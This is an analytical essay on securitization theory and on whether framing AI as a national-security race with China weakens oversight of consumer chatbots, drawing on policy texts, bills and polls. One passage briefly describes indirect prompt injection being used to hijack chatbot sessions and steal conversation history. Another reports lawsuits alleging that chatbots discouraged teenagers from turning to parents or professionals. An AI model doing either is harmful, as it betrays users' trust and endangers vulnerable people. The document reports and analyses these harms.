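# How national security framing of AI shapes safety regulation

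## Securitization theory and the oversight of consumer AI

National security framing of artificial intelligence (AI) means describing the technology mainly as a matter of defence, rival powers or the survival of the state. Governments and AI companies increasingly talk this way. But most people encounter AI in consumer products such as chatbots, companion apps and image generators, and it isn't obvious how this framing affects the rules for those products.

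In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old spends months talking to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, and is hospitalized after an episode of self-harm. The state legislature then considers a bill that would require companies to test such products for risks to minors before releasing them. At the hearing, an opponent of the bill does not dispute what happened to the teenager, but argues that every month American companies spend on testing gives China a month's advantage. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes real lawsuits over similar harm, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and that some discouraged users from turning to parents or professionals.

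If an opponent persuades legislators to reject a chatbot safety bill on national security grounds, the bill fails for a reason unrelated to whether the chatbot is safe. International relations scholars have studied this kind of shift since the end of the Cold War. They call it securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

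### How an issue becomes a security issue

In the late 1980s, specialists were arguing over whether "security" should mean only military force or also include poverty, migration and the environment. Ole Wæver, then at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, thought both sides had failed to ask what turns a problem into a security problem. The question mattered because the word would cover all of politics if every serious problem counted. In *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson trace the answer from a 1989 working paper to *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Wæver wrote with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. The three and their colleagues became known as the Copenhagen School.

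Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 illustrates the basic terms of securitization theory. Tony Blair, the prime minister, was the securitizing actor, the person who declares that something valued is in danger. He told the country that Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction threatened it, which was a securitizing move, a statement that presents something as an existential threat. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) treat "existential" as a kind of shorthand for a threat severe enough to endanger the foundations of the existing order, so it need not mean literal extinction. The referent object is whatever the speaker claims to be protecting, here Britain and its allies. The audience is the people whose acceptance the move needs, here the public and Parliament. Blair wanted them to accept an exceptional measure, a war. Later theorists added variants, including macrosecuritization, where the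 referent object is larger than one state, and risk-based securitization, where the speaker talks more about long-run risk than imminent danger.

A securitizing move is an attempt that can fail. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel 2007) sets out and criticises the three conditions that the 1998 book says affect its chances. The speaker has to follow the grammar of security by claiming that survival is at stake, that the issue comes before everything else, and that there is no time to wait. The speaker also needs a position of authority, so that the audience is inclined to listen. Finally, the alleged threat must have features that make the claim easier to believe. Blair had the office of prime minister and its intelligence reports, and Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the accusation did not sound far-fetched.

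The Copenhagen School also places issues on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state takes no interest in non-politicized issues. Officials debate politicized issues, make decisions about them and allocate money to them. A securitized issue takes priority over other business and is removed from ordinary bargaining. The chatbot bill starts as a politicized issue, and the opponent at the hearing tries to securitize it. The opponent is the securitizing actor, the country's position against China is the referent object, and the legislators are the audience.

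The exceptional measure is harder to spot, because speakers at the hearing ask the legislature to leave alone a product it would otherwise regulate, rather than to authorize a war or an emergency decree. That request can still fit the theory. Stritzel reports Wæver's view that the main effect of security talk is to make an audience tolerate violations of rules that people would otherwise have obeyed. The fit is loose in one respect, since in the classic cases the state gains the freedom to act and here a private company does. A legislator who weighs lost competitiveness against the bill's benefit to children is doing ordinary politics. The term "securitization" applies only when the mention of a rival cuts that weighing short.

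This analysis does not show legislators whether China would in fact gain from the bill, and the omission is deliberate. Wæver borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a performative utterance, a sentence that does something instead of describing something. "I bequeath my watch to my brother", in a will, is neither true nor false; it either takes effect or fails. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) treats "security" in the same way. A representative of the state who utters the word moves a development into a special area and claims the right to use whatever means will block it. The analyst then asks what the claim does, not whether it is accurate. The Iraq case shows that a security claim can take effect even when it is inaccurate. Parliament voted for war, and the investigators who searched Iraq afterwards found no stockpiles of the weapons.

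Calling an issue securitized does not show whether the threat is real. Two people can agree that a speaker made a securitizing move and that a legislature accepted it, even if one sees Chinese progress in AI as a grave danger and the other sees it as a lobbyist's talking point. To settle their disagreement, they would need separate evidence about what testing costs and what a rival gains from the delay.

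### Audiences, settings and routines

Critics soon noticed that early securitization theory was inconsistent about who decides what counts as a security problem. Wæver wrote in 1995 that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be so, while the 1998 book made this depend on the audience's consent. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq emphasized the audience and its context, describing securitization as something speakers and listeners do together in a particular setting. In *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) separate moral support, the public's agreement that the threat is real, from formal support, a mandate to act such as a vote in the legislature. Drawing on work by Paul Roe, they point out that Blair went to war with formal support but without the public's moral support. The most important audience is therefore the "enabling audience",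 which can empower someone to act. An AI company that wants to stop a consumer bill may need only a committee majority, whatever voters think of companion apps. Balzacq and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers have no agreed test for acceptance. One proposal is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees, and the test does not specify how large a change is enough.

A second group of scholars, sometimes called the Paris School and associated with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, studies routine practice rather than speeches. In their account, police officers, border guards and intelligence officials make security through their daily work, including the databases they link, the categories they use and the problems they decide to handle together. Bigo argues that this work placed migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking on one "security continuum", and that social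 inequality dropped out as a way of understanding any of them. Law can also do this without attracting much notice. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Tugba Basaran's study of airport waiting zones, which look like exceptional spaces but which governments often set up through ordinary legislation. Anyone who studies AI by searching only for dramatic speeches about China will miss the exemption clause, the procurement category and the agency that acquires a file because it already handles similar ones. If security framing weakens the oversight of consumer products, part of the effect may come through channels like these, without any public mention of security.

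### Whether security status is worth having

Wæver rejects the common assumption that security is good and more of it is better. He prefers desecuritization, which means returning an issue from the security agenda to ordinary political bargaining. He argues that security language evokes threat and defence, gives the state the leading role, and lets those in power decide what the emergency requires. He compares pressing them for change to playing a game in which the opponent can change the rules at any time.

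Wæver's programme, which had the slogan "less security, more politics", was modelled on Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments tied "order" to the survival of the system, so almost any contact with the West, or any demand from below, could count as a threat and justify repression. Reformers had to keep their challenges below the threshold for repression. Western governments that favoured détente, the easing of tension between the blocs in the 1970s and 1980s, tried to raise that threshold by reassuring Eastern governments, so that more subjects could be treated as politics or trade.

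Hansen (2012) argues in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that securitization carries a right to keep information from the public, so an audience that has accepted a security claim may never learn the facts that would change its mind. This makes exceptional measures easier to agree to than to revoke.

The argument against Wæver is that security status brings money and attention, which some problems badly need. Buzan made this case for the environment, where the security label signals danger, sets priorities and can mobilise a response that ordinary politics would not. Losing security status can also hurt people. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's research on Sierra Leone after the civil war, where policy treated male former fighters as a security matter and cut female former fighters off from the funding and attention that the men received. Hansen calls this outcome silencing, because the issue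 leaves the security agenda without reaching the ordinary political debate that Wæver had in mind. Wæver concedes that responsibility will occasionally require securitization to "block the worst".

Wæver had a further objection to treating the environment as a security issue, and it applies fairly well to AI. The word "security" takes its force from a tradition in which it means a contest of wills, with one side trying to impose itself on another. Polluters mostly do not intend the damage they cause, and presumably neither do the makers of companion apps. A rival state does have a will that a speaker can point to, so the opponent of the chatbot bill can use the language of security more easily than the parents of the injured teenager can, even if the parents have the better case.

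### Two kinds of harm, two kinds of law

The opponent's argument also depends on the breadth of the word "AI". American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, who complain that the media describe them all simply as AI legislation. They cite two state laws that the press treated as landmarks of the same kind, although Colorado's AI Act covers discrimination by automated decision systems and California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An objection that has some force against one law may have none against the other, but the shared label makes it easy to apply to both.

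Consumer harms need to be distinguished from security harms. Consumer harms fall on the people who use a product or whose data and likeness it exploits. They include deception, emotional dependence, loss of privacy, and physical or psychological injury. Curl and Rozenshtein describe companion apps engineered to hold users' attention with personalised content and simulated empathy, which can crowd out other relationships and deepen the loneliness the apps seemed to relieve. Security harms fall on states, infrastructure or the public at large, and usually involve an adversary. They include cyberattacks, espionage, autonomous weapons, and help with building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

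Legislators have written separate laws for consumer chatbots and frontier models. California's SB 243 and a New York law address companion chatbots. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and set civil penalties for those that don't. The frontier laws are an early sign that concern about security can lead to regulation as well as prevent it.

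Some problems with consumer AI can be treated as either privacy or security issues. Curl and Rozenshtein describe indirect prompt injection, in which attackers feed a chatbot hidden instructions. Some attackers have used it to take over a user's session and steal the conversation history, which a regulator could treat as a loss of privacy or as a cyberattack. Similarly, the intimate details that people tell a companion app are a privacy matter, but they also become a national security matter when someone asks whether a foreign government could obtain them.

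Consumer harms are also hard to regulate for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. Clinical addiction is hard to tell from enthusiasm. Companies often hold the only data on how people use their products. Because many things affect a teenager's mental health, it is hard to attribute an injury to a chatbot. In the United States, rules about what software may say to people raise First Amendment problems. Some users also get support from these products that they could not get elsewhere. These factors would slow a companion chatbot bill even in a country with no geopolitical competitors, so the fact that a product faces few rules is poor evidence that security talk is the cause.

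The other distinction is between two legal tools, safety rules and liability. A safety rule imposes a duty that applies before harm occurs, such as testing, disclosure or registration; the bill in the invented case would create one. Liability is the duty to compensate for harm after it occurs, and the parents' lawsuit would rest on it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that liability under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, compensates the injured and also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, because they may have to pay.

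Safety rules suit irreversible harms, such as a teenager's death, but rule-makers must predict the harm in advance and may write rules that are too broad, especially for a technology with so many uses. Liability lets courts and legislators learn from what actually went wrong, but only after people have been injured.

The argument that regulation harms competition with China applies more directly to testing requirements than to lawsuits. A testing requirement delays a product's release, which is what opponents object to. A lawsuit does not directly delay a release, though the fear of large damages may make a company slower or more cautious. A legislature could therefore drop a testing bill in the name of competition with China and still leave parents free to sue, or it could protect companies from both. Evidence that security framing has weakened one of these forms of consumer AI oversight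 does not show what has happened to the other.

The shield claim is that security framing leaves consumer AI products with less oversight than they would otherwise have.

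## Threat, race, sovereignty and risk: four frames told apart

"Security framing" covers several arguments, and only some of them favour lighter rules. Suppose four witnesses testify on the hypothetical companion chatbot bill. The first uses the threat frame and warns that a hostile government could manipulate young Americans through companion apps, so security officials need the power to shut such apps down. The second uses the race frame and repeats the argument about losing ground to China. The third uses the sovereignty frame, objects that American teenagers are confiding in a foreign-owned app, and wants the state to favour domestic apps that keep the data in the country. The fourth uses the risk frame, which involves no enemy, and says that long emotional conversations make self-harm more likely among vulnerable users. This witness asks for testing, age checks and regular reports to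 a regulator.

| Frame | What is in danger | Source of the danger | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | The state, its people or humanity | An enemy, or a technology beyond control | Defence, by exceptional means if necessary |
| Race | The state's lead over a rival | A faster rival, and anything at home that causes delay | Speed, investment, fewer constraints |
| Sovereignty | The state's power to decide for itself | Dependence on foreign technology or foreign rules | Domestic technology, control over data and foreign suppliers |
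| Risk | People or systems that an authority can manage | Conditions that make harm more likely | Testing, monitoring, safety margins |

National security framing includes the race frame, and also the threat frame when the state is in danger. Regulation itself is part of the danger only in the race frame, and this idea is the core of the argument that lighter rules help a country win.

Speakers often combine the threat and race frames. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) treats the idea of an arms race as one driver of threat-based securitization. But governments can use the two frames to justify opposite policies in the name of national security. A government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons may order developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which slows the developers down. A government that fears losing to China may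 pay them to go faster. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence.

"Sovereignty" has the least settled meaning of the four. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, borrow four senses of the word from the political scientist Stephen Krasner:

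- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, including data. South Korea's data protection authority was exercising it when it investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data overseas.
- Domestic sovereignty is effective authority inside the country.
- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from that authority. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the South Korean government's position, and the episode spurred Korean efforts to build national language models.
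- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which small countries now pursue through shared AI projects.

In the DeepSeek investigation, a sovereignty concern increased the oversight of a consumer chatbot. The same concern could equally lead a government to be lenient with a domestic developer so that it can catch up. Yew and colleagues also point out that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres, often to governments that wanted independence from foreign firms. The supplier then gets to define what sovereignty means.

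### Threats and risks

The distinction between threat and risk comes from research on climate change, a danger with no enemy behind it. Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates the direct causes of harm from the conditions that make harm possible. A foreign fleet that may shell a port is a direct cause, so the state defends the port. Houses on a flood plain are a condition that turns heavy rain into a disaster. The state manages that danger with building rules, drainage and insurance, and the work never ends because the flood plain remains. Corry calls this second approach riskification and regards it as a separate process from securitization.

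Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, draw a similar distinction but treat threat-oriented and risk-oriented framing as two types of securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt this scheme to AI. In threat-based securitization, a speaker describes direct harm to something valued and cites its survival to justify secrecy and unconstrained action. In risk-based securitization, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. In normal politics, officials weigh the issue against other goods and accept trade-offs.

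The shield claim depends partly on whether risk-based securitization counts as securitization. If every precaution counts, almost any testing rule for chatbots becomes evidence that security framing produces regulation, and the shield claim fails by definition. On Corry's view, the same rule has nothing to do with securitization. The fairer test is to compare how the threat and race frames affect consumer oversight with how the risk frame does.

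Risk-based securitization is also hard to distinguish from normal politics. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on the training and testing of models above a certain threshold. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that aviation and pharmaceutical regulators impose similar duties without invoking security. They still classify the order as risk-based securitization because it singles AI out for special treatment and connects it to national security. A reader could reasonably call it ordinary regulation with some security vocabulary.

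### When humanity is the thing in danger

Buzan and Wæver developed the idea of macrosecuritization in 2009 to describe a large danger, usually to humanity as a whole, around which many smaller security claims are organized. A practical weakness is that no world authority can act on humanity's behalf, so any response depends on agreement among the major powers. Buzan and Wæver suggested that a state is a more durable referent object than humanity because it has a clear outsider to define itself against. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Nathan Sears's 2023 dissertation, which found that rivalry between great powers was the main reason earlier attempts at macrosecuritization failed.

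National and global security sometimes align. If the United States makes AI companies protect their most advanced models from Chinese theft, criminals and terrorists will also find them harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with biological weapons. The United States ended its own programme partly to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries, states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only later, and the world became safer as a result. But they also describe a scenario in which a state that fears permanent defeat attacks a rival's data centres before the rival can finish a decisive AI system.

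The most famous security claim about AI is hard to place in these categories. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat-based macrosecuritization, because it presents AI as an existential danger, calls for urgent action and groups AI with dangers that have led to exceptional measures.

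That seems too confident. The signatories of the 2023 statement spoke of mitigating a risk, named no enemy, and asked for no particular measure, exceptional or otherwise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, in the risk-based category, even though the scientists' 2024 Beijing statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". So the size of the danger cannot be the difference between the two categories. The Beijing scientists proposed technical research and international governance, but people could sign the 2023 statement whether they wanted a ban, a licensing system, or careful American companies to develop advanced AI first. On the test of who is threatened, by whom, and what should follow, the 2023 statement is clear only about who is threatened.

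### Senator Sanders's national emergency

Three years later, on 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, named a remedy when he told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the words had no legal effect, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. As a securitizing move, though, the speech depended on an audience accepting the claim and acting on it, not on legal force.

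Sanders called AI a national emergency, but his main referent object was humanity. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, reported that his prepared remarks warned of risks to human survival as well as the economy and cited extinction warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The source of the danger was also unusual for a speech about national security, since Sanders feared that AI systems would escape human control and blamed the wealthy men who own the companies, whom he calls "AI oligarchs", rather than China.

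His remedy was legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, an idea he had introduced in September with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would:

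- ban the development and deployment of both kinds of system
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place
- let that agency monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence
- punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with the "corporate death penalty"
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements, and to policies such as export controls, that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

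The summary compares the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such prison terms are an exceptional remedy, and they restrict AI companies, which shows that security language does not always protect them.

Neither a policy tool nor a metaphor is enough to identify a frame. Supporters of the race frame use export controls to keep a rival behind, whereas Sen. Bernie Sanders wants them as part of a worldwide prohibition. In his office's May release, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he welcomed negotiations with Beijing and asked for progress towards a treaty against superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that he also urged Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development, quoting the head of the CIA's comparison of AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". Supporters of the race frame could use the same comparison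 to argue for a crash programme to build the models first.

Sanders also went beyond the threat frame. In *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella (2026) quotes him conceding that the experts' fears might be misplaced but adding that he "would rather be safe than sorry", which is precautionary reasoning. He pointed out that the authorities would investigate a manufacturer whose toy injured children and close a restaurant that made its customers sick. Casar had made a similar comparison in September, complaining in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Both men were applying consumer-protection arguments to a much larger danger.

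The bill mostly leaves out the consumer harms. Sanders mentioned children's emotional well-being and privacy in his speech, but the bill's summary contains nothing about companion apps, age checks or emotional dependence. A regulator that read the first definition broadly might apply it to general-purpose models that already power consumer chatbots. The bill would then restrict those products because of their general ability, but it would not affect a less capable companion app that encouraged a teenager's self-harm. Security language can therefore produce very strict rules that still omit the one the parents at the hearing asked for.

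So far the move has not succeeded. No vote followed the speech, and Gioino reports that the bill has not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Public concern could help him. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though believing in the risk doesn't mean supporting a ban. Tony Blair had Parliament's formal support for the Iraq war without the public's moral support. Sanders may be starting to gain the public's moral support without formal support from Congress.

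A bill from July 2026 fits the threat frame better. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. The companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. Here too, the sponsors argued for more duties on AI companies on security grounds.

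### Counting frames in American documents

Individual speeches don't show how AI is typically framed. To look for patterns, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

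These writers rarely discussed regulation and adversaries in the same passage. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

The contrast is sharpest between two official documents: a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the president and Congress, and Biden's 2023 order. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes assigned in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report.

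They attribute the difference mainly to institutions, since a security commission tends to look for threats while the White House has to run the whole government. They also consider the party in power, because the threat-oriented documents came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-oriented ones from Biden's, but they call this evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on AI had a section on protecting the American advantage, while his 2020 order on the government's own use of AI treated security more as managing indirect consequences.

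The institutional explanation is plausible, but comparing two documents written four years apart cannot distinguish it from the others. ChatGPT's release in 2022, between the two documents, gave the White House many more everyday uses of AI to worry about. The percentages also depend heavily on a document's subject. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background research for legislators, scored 43.7% on "militarization", four times the commission's figure. A neutral survey of military AI will score high on this measure without anyone making a securitizing move. The published figures also do not separate passages that call for regulation from passages that complain about it, a difference that matters a great deal for the shield claim.

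The choice of texts also limits the study. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. That works for comparing kinds of security talk, but it cannot show how much of American AI policy uses security talk. The search would probably have missed a consumer agency's guidance on chatbots, for example.

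### "Safety" in three jurisdictions

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) took a more mechanical approach that also covers the European Union and China. They looked at which words were most closely associated with "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025, and found "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments use the word for different things. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product that needs certification, the United States as an engineering system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

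The method works as follows. A program takes the first 15 words of a text, records which terms appear among them, moves forward one word and repeats this to the end. Each group of 15 is a window. Guo and Zhang then calculate a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) for each pair of terms:

$$\text{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both words. The top line compares how often the two words appear together with how often they would if they occurred independently. The bottom line adjusts for how common the pair is, so scores run from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together.

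Guo and Zhang publish window counts for each pair. Their formula and scores also imply totals of about 7,450 windows for the EU, 2,000 for the United States and 6,200 for China, from which we can calculate the counts expected by chance.

| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest word to "safety" | health | robustness | stability |
| Score | 0.517 | 0.383 | 0.242 |
| Windows with "safety" | 1,626 | 280 | 2,294 |
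| Windows with the closest word | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Windows with both | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| Windows with both expected by chance | about 213 | about 2 | about 50 |

In the EU texts, "safety" and "health" appear in the same window more than three times as often as expected by chance. This happens in hundreds of windows, so the result looks solid. It also fits the long European tradition of product safety law, which protects people from physical injury.

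The American result is much weaker. A word that occurs once falls into 15 windows, because the window is 15 words long and moves one word at a time. The paper's counts confirm this, since "machine learning" occurs 8 times in the American texts and falls into 120 windows. So "robustness", with 15 windows, almost certainly occurs once, as does "reliability", which came second with a score of 0.342. The overlaps suggest that "robustness" stood next to "safety" in the processed text and that "reliability" stood about three words away. A single list of desirable qualities in one document would produce both results, so the finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering property may rest on one sentence.

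Among more common terms, which appear in at least 100 American windows, the closest to "safety" are "product" (score 0.192) and "harm" (0.182). These associations are weaker than those of the rarer terms, but they rest on far more text and look more like consumer protection than engineering. They also bring the American texts closer to the European ones than Guo and Zhang conclude.

The lower Chinese score, by contrast, can make the connection between "stability" and *anquan* look weaker than it is. *Anquan* covers both safety and security, and China has built much of its AI regulation on the term. It appears in more than a third of all the Chinese windows, so almost everything appears near it by chance, and even a word closely tied to it gets a modest score. Of the 135 windows with "stability", 128 also contain *anquan*, about 95%, compared with 73% for "health" and "safety" in Europe. The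 Chinese score rests on only about nine occurrences of "stability", which makes it more reliable than the American result and less reliable than the European one.

It is also unclear which American texts Guo and Zhang used, since they give no full list and name only Biden's 2023 order. They count 26 occurrences of "safety" and 209 of "automated system", which is odd for a collection built around an order on safe and secure AI. "Automated systems" is characteristic of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding White House document from October 2022 that deals largely with discrimination and privacy. The counts suggest, but don't prove, that this or a similar text makes up much of the sample.

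Readers can learn little from either study about American policy since January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells submitted their article in November 2024 and cite no American policy documents from after that year. The period Guo and Zhang studied runs into 2025, but without a list of their texts, readers can't tell whether they included any from the second Trump administration.

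Even a perfect collection of policy texts would not show how laws are enforced. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy documents record an ideal and that officials may act differently. A European law can repeatedly pair "health" with "safety" even if no inspector ever examines a companion app, and an American agency can sue a chatbot company under a general law against deception that never mentions AI.

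The gap is worse for the shield claim than for most questions, because the claim is largely about oversight that never happens. If the committee drops the chatbot bill after hearing about China, there is no rule text for a program to analyze. Evidence of the effect would have to come from hearing records, votes, and the investigations that regulators opened or abandoned.

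## The claim that security framing shields consumer products, premise by premise

Set out as an argument, the shield claim has four premises:

1. Influential actors present AI as a national security matter.
2. The audience that decides on the rules accepts this.
3. The framing covers AI as a whole, so it reaches consumer products.
4. Because of the framing, legislators or regulators block, narrow or delay rules on those products.

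The argument depends most on the fourth premise. The other three describe how security framing could affect a chatbot rule, but the legislature could still pass the rule even if all three were true.

### Who makes the argument, and against which rules

An early version of the claim appears in *US China AI Race*, a 2023 essay by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies. The essay argues that industry and security officials use the idea of a race with China to resist regulation of big American firms. Legislators who accept the idea come to see a technology company as a strategic national asset rather than a seller of commercial products.

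Most of the institute's examples predate ChatGPT. In 2018 a photographer captured the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, took to a congressional hearing. If asked about breaking up the company, he planned to say that this would strengthen Chinese companies. He also warned senators that consent rules for facial recognition could leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 an industry lobby group published a paper on the national security dangers of several antitrust bills, and twelve former defence officials signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that were linked to Big Tech or took its money. A year later a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race in arguing against a federal privacy bill. Privacy and consent rules protect consumers, so these cases also support the third premise, that the framing reaches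 ordinary products.

The same argument has since entered debates over AI rules, as the online publication Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and tied the rivalry to every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that the labs call foreign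 AI an existential threat to attract the regulation they want and avoid the kind they don't.

Much of what companies say about China falls short of a securitizing move, which presents something as a threat to survival. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made such a move when he wrote that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. A warning that state laws will slow innovation is an economic argument even if it mentions China, so counting mentions of China overstates how often companies securitize AI. The speakers also want different policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites China as a reason for tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. The first premise therefore holds in the United States, but we can't infer from it which rules will suffer.

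### Whether the audience accepts it

Most Americans think U.S. leadership in AI is important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it the full 10. Respondents were less emphatic in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Of 3,488 adults, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats), 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important.

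The second premise also requires the audience to accept the race as a reason to give up safety rules, and most people reject that trade in polls. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. An earlier survey by the same firm found that most voters also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down, so they did care about the race. In Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9% preferred speed. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt that warns of America losing its lead, so the result can't be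 attributed to a sponsor who wanted it.

These polls show what people choose when they see both sides of the tradeoff, but not whether hearing about China changed anyone's mind. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked respondents about AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support for policies that limit rapid development fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. This is the best evidence that the argument changes public opinion. But the project describes no control group, so some of the shift may come from asking people the same question twice, the second time just after questions about the Chinese Communist Party.

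An older experiment did have a control group. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told every respondent that an AI arms race was beginning and then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles:

- An official argued for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

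The article about staying ahead barely changed anyone's views. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military AI spending by 27%. But even the control group had read that a race was under way, so the experiment may understate the race frame's effect on people who haven't been thinking about it. The survey questions were also about military spending and cooperation with China, which are quite different from rules on chatbots.

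State legislators are the audience that matters for a state chatbot bill. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment from late 2021 that sent each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story, for instance about growing competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Stories raised engagement, meaning clicks and webinar sign-ups or attendance, by 30% over an email with basic information about the sender. Economic and geopolitical emails did no better than social and ethical ones with legislators of either party. That counts against the idea that legislators respond especially strongly to China, although clicking on a link is very different from voting, and the experiment predates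 ChatGPT.

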